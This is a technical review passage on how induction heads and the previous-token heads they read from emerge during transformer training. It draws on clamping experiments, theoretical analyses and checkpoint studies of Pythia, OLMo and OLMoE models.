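The model first learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50 percent accuracy. Accuracy stayed at that level for a while, then the loss dropped abruptly and accuracy reached 99.99 percent. Induction heads formed in the second layer at the same time. The solution also worked on characters and label pairs that the model had not seen in training.

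#### What the first layer contributes

Singh and colleagues tested whether the first-layer heads also affect the answer directly. They removed these heads' outputs from the direct path to the output while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged. Accuracy fell from 99.99 to 99.98 percent. At checkpoints from before the abrupt change, the same removal raised the loss. First-layer heads can therefore help directly early in training and stop doing so later, and the writer-reader calculation leaves out this direct effect. The test covered the whole first layer, so it does not show whether the heads that later became previous-token heads were among those that helped.

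Three of the eight first-layer heads (heads 1, 2 and 5) became previous-token heads. To find out how they affect the second layer, the researchers removed groups of first-layer heads while keeping either the second layer's attention patterns or its values as they were without the removal. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| First-layer heads removed | Second-layer patterns kept | Second-layer values kept |
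|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |
| All eight | 55% | 11% |

The previous-token heads work almost entirely by changing where second-layer heads attend, while the other five change what those heads copy. This model therefore relies on value composition much more than the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied. With attention patterns held fixed, it does better with no first-layer heads than with only the previous-token heads, probably because the previous-token heads' output interferes with copying.

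The researchers then left only one head active in each layer, kept the second-layer values, and looked for pairs that beat random guessing between the two labels. First-layer head 2 worked with second-layer heads 1, 2 and 3. First-layer head 1 worked with second-layer head 3, and first-layer head 5 worked with second-layer heads 1 and 3. The best pair, first-layer head 2 with second-layer head 3, reached 90 percent. Several second-layer heads can therefore read from the same first-layer head, and some of them can also read from others. This is good causal evidence for a shared signal in a small model, but it does not test whether the three second-layer heads that read from first-layer head 2 respond to the same directions in its output.

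#### Redundant readers

Removing any one induction head hardly changed the model's accuracy. The largest drop, about 1 percentage point, came from removing head 3 in the second layer. Yet the model could reach 98 percent accuracy with head 3 as the only active second-layer head, or with the other seven active and head 3 switched off.

More readers sped up learning, as the calculation predicts. When Singh and colleagues trained the model from scratch with only one second-layer head active, it solved the task whichever head they chose, but later than with all eight. However, the square-root rule does not fit well. It predicts that eight readers learn twice as fast as two, but the model learned almost as fast with only head 3 and one other head as it did with all eight. Unequal starting strengths could be one reason.

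#### Clamping parts of the circuit

The researchers used a method they call clamping to find out what causes the plateau. From the first training step, they hold part of the computation at its ideal result and let the rest of the model learn around it. This differs from testing checkpoints of an ordinary run, where all the parts have developed together. In the writer-reader calculation, clamping the writer means setting $a$ to 1 throughout.

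They clamped activations rather than weights because, when they copied a finished first layer into a new model, the second layer learned much faster if both models had started from the same random weights. Models with different starting weights write the same information to different subspaces of the residual stream, so later layers have to learn which subspace to read.

In these experiments, only head 3 was active in the second layer. Where the paper gives a duration, it is how long the drop in loss lasted.

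| Clamped part | Still to be learned | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention pattern | Writing, matching and copying | Much the same |
| Whole first-layer computation | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 |
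| Induction head's attention pattern | Copying | Smooth decline, no plateau |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

The training curve is smooth or nearly smooth only when a single part remains to be learned. Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact. One attends to the previous token and writes its identity, another matches the induction head's query with that information, and a third copies the label to the output.

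Having a writer already in place therefore shortens the abrupt change but does not remove it, because matching and copying still depend on each other. The experiment may overstate how much a writer helps, because the clamp gives the reader the previous token's identity in isolation, whereas a natural previous-token head adds it to a stream that already holds other information.

A third part also makes the plateau harder to leave. If each strength starts at 0.01, the product of two is one ten-thousandth, while the product of three is one millionth. Singh and colleagues prove that a loss built on a product of three learned vectors has a saddle point at zero, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at a minimum.

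Clamping experiments also showed why some data delay the change. Increasing the number of characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. An induction head can therefore form late for reasons other than a late previous-token head.

### The abrupt change in language models

Olsson and colleagues had already reported a similar jump in models trained on ordinary text. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with at least two layers, most of this ability appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the same narrow window in which induction heads formed. One-layer models, in which no head can use another's output, formed no induction heads. When the researchers changed the architecture to shift the timing of the jump,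 the heads and the ability still appeared together.

The heads that read these signals are at different depths in different models. Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of small attention-only models and mostly in the second-to-last layer of five- or six-layer models with MLPs. In models with 24 and 40 layers, most were in the first half.

We would expect a sudden change from the calculation and the clamping experiments, but seeing one does not prove that the same interaction causes it. Olsson and colleagues call their evidence for large models mainly correlational, and it concerns the role of induction heads in in-context learning, not why the heads appear suddenly.

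The timing also depends on the training set-up. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size $B$ (the number of sequences per update) and the context size $C$ (the number of tokens per sequence). The number of updates before induction heads emerge is approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

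With 1,024-token sequences, the formula gives about 2,800 updates for a batch of 16 and 780 for a batch of 512. The larger batch still needs more text, about 407 million tokens instead of 46 million. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986.

Model size, which ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with the square-root rule, since larger models have more heads that could become readers. But the number that do may grow slowly with model size, and larger models also differ in their learning rates and starting weights.

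The training data also matter. Induction heads did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, and they were weaker when the training text contained fewer repeated pairs of tokens. A head that writes a signal and the heads that read it can strengthen each other only if their combined effect often improves predictions on the training text.

### Theories of how the circuit develops

Mathematical work can follow every part of the circuit through training, but only in simplified models. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, study text from random Markov chains, in which each token depends on a fixed set of earlier positions. They prove that training converges to a generalised induction head and describe three phases:

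1. The MLP learns which earlier positions matter.
2. Each first-layer head comes to attend to one of those positions.
3. The second attention layer strengthens its comparison between the current history and earlier ones.

In this account, the heads that write the shared signal form before the part of the model that reads it reaches full strength. The model differs from a language model in ways that could affect this order. Its first-layer heads attend to tokens based only on their distance, within a fixed window. Its MLP has a special form chosen for the analysis, and training follows the average gradient over all possible data in infinitely small steps.

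Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, found a different sequence in experiments. Their two-layer model has to infer which of three tasks a list of examples comes from and then answer for a new item. Accuracy rose in three jumps, each with its own circuit:

| Accuracy | First layer attends to | Second layer attends to |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | The new item | The new item |
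| About 75% | Labels in the examples | The new item |
| 100% | From each label back to its item | Labels in the examples |

In the last circuit, the first layer combines each item with the label after it, much as a previous-token head would, and the second layer reads the combined information. The two attention patterns appeared at the same jump, which is consistent with each depending on the other. The first layer had already served two other purposes by then, so its heads were not untrained when this circuit formed.

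With several heads per layer, the jumps in accuracy were less visible, but individual circuits still changed abruptly. A large model could therefore have a smooth loss curve even if the components that write and read shared signals change suddenly. The simplified setup used synthetic vectors instead of words, included only three tasks, and applied an MLP only after both attention layers.

#### Competition and cooperation

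The calculation with one writer assumes that the model has no other way to lower the loss. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when the model has another way. The paper's two-layer model has one head per layer and has to complete a pair of tokens that appeared earlier. It learns mainly along four directions in the weights. Three of them build the parts of the induction circuit that attend to the previous token, match tokens, and read out the result. These three directions correspond closely to the three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues found by clamping. The model uses the fourth direction to memorise which token usually follows which.

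Memorisation is a single step, so the model learns it first. It then answers many examples correctly, and those examples no longer contribute to the gradient of the induction circuit. Let $f_r$ be the share of rare tokens, which the model cannot memorise, and $f_v$ the share of common tokens followed by something other than their usual partner. Musat and colleagues prove that the induction circuit's gradient shrinks by a factor of approximately

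$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

If both shares are 10 percent, the factor is 0.19. In the writer-reader calculation, this would make learning take about five times as long. Repetition speeds up learning, because the gradient is about $b$ times as large when the relevant pair appears $b$ times among a large number of irrelevant ones.

A version with three layers comes closest to a shared signal. Its three heads can form an induction circuit in three ways, since the writer can be in the first layer with a reader in the second or third, or in the second layer with a reader in the third. The starting weights determined which circuit won. The boundary between starting weights that led to different winners was sharp, except between the two circuits that use the first-layer head as their writer. Musat and colleagues describe these two as cooperating, because strengthening the writer for one reader also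 helps the other. This effect underlies the square-root rule, though they infer it from which circuit wins and from individual training runs rather than by measuring the writer's gradient.

The proofs rest on strong assumptions:

- The model's core analysis has no MLPs or layer normalisation.
- Token and position embeddings are all perpendicular to one another.
- Tokens are interchangeable, apart from their memorised partners.
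- Each head writes to its own fixed subspace, separate from every other head's.

The last assumption removes part of the problem, because in a real model the writer and readers have to learn to use the same subspace. Singh and colleagues' results with copied first layers suggest that this can take much of the training time. Musat and colleagues sketch an extension to models that learn what their heads write.

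They train all the parts they analyse at the same time. They note that most earlier theory trains one component at a time and holds the others fixed. Such a proof can show that each part is learnable, but the researcher then partly chooses the order in which the writer and reader appear.

### Which appears first in a large model?

No published checkpoint study of a large language model seems to measure when a head that writes a shared signal appears relative to the components that read it. The closest, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), examined ten checkpoints from each of three models. The table gives the training tokens, in billions, at the first checkpoint that passed each milestone.

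| Model | At least 3 induction heads | At least 30 previous-token heads | Half of all heads use the first token as a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 | 6 | 300 |
| OLMo 1B | 23 | 117 | 264 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 | 20 | 419 |

In OLMo, the induction heads that read the signals seem to appear long before the previous-token heads that write them, but this order is uncertain. The milestone for previous-token heads requires ten times as many heads as the one for induction heads, so a few early previous-token heads could have supported the induction heads all along. OLMoE has passed both milestones by its earliest public checkpoint. Pythia passes both somewhere between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, and either kind of head could have come first.

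*Spectral Probe-Circuits* gives examples of a previous-token head in layer 3 (L3H5) and an induction head in layer 4 (L4H4) of Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers. L4H4 could read from L3H5 because it is in a later layer, but that does not establish that it does. Pythia has many more checkpoints than Xu sampled. Aoyama and colleagues consider it the only public model family with checkpoints early enough to capture induction heads emerging.

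Attention sinks form on a separate schedule. In OLMo, the share of heads that use the first token as a sink jumped from 7 to 70 percent between 117 and 264 billion training tokens, long after the induction heads had formed. In OLMoE and Pythia, the share rose gradually. Layers 0 and 1 never had such heads in any of the models. This may be because a component in a later layer writes the vector that marks the first token, as in LLaMa2, but Xu did not look for that component.

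#### Readers that come and go

The heads that read a signal can change after the model has learned to use it. In all three models, only about a third of the heads that were among either the first induction heads to form or the final ones were in both groups. In Pythia, L5H7 was initially one of the two strongest induction heads but later fell to the threshold for counting as one, while L7H0 was not an induction head at first but became a strong one. Previous-token heads were much more stable in Pythia and OLMo, though not in OLMoE. If the head that writes a signal persists, new heads could easily learn to read it, since the signal is already in the residual stream. Xu's results are consistent with this but do not link particular readers to particular writers.

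The heads that carry grammatical number also change during training. In Pythia 1B, according to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), two heads in layer 15 at first carry almost all the information about whether a verb should be singular or plural. By training step 18,000, a head in layer 13 has become the most important, and it remains so. Such shifts often continue after the model's behaviour has stabilised, so a circuit found in a fully trained model may not be the one that first solved the task.

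Readers of the same kind can also form at different times. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) follows a two-layer model with two previous-token heads in layer 0 and two induction heads in layer 1. One induction head develops several thousand steps after the other. In the writer-reader calculation, all readers gain strength at the same speed, so the delay must come from something the calculation leaves out. The two induction heads specialise in different data, which is a plausible cause.

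#### Writers of more abstract signals

The heads that write function vectors, which are signals that identify the task, appear later in training than induction heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Induction scores rise sharply and then level off, while function-vector scores keep rising slowly until the end of training, so a shared signal does not have to appear abruptly. The comparison does not include the components that read function vectors, so it does not show whether they were already in place when function-vector heads emerged.

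Finding the component that writes a signal can be difficult even after training. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces the behavior of a copy-suppressing head to the first-layer MLP. In models of three sizes, replacing that MLP's output with its output on a matched text without the repetition reduces the head's attention to the repeated item. None of this effect travels through the direct connection between the MLP and the head. It passes through other components, which the study does not identify, and any of them could write the signal that the head reads. A checkpoint study that tracked only when the MLP and the suppressing head develop would miss these intermediate components.

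The experiment by Merullo and colleagues on the inhibition signal in Pythia-160M is still the best direct evidence about whether a signal's writer or its readers form first in a language model. In early checkpoints, later parts of the model already responded to the direction that the finished writer would use. A similar test could be run on the previous-token signal by adding a finished previous-token head's output to early checkpoints and recording when later heads begin to attend differently. Comparing that training step with the step at which the previous-token head starts attending to the previous token would show whether the readers or the writer formed first.
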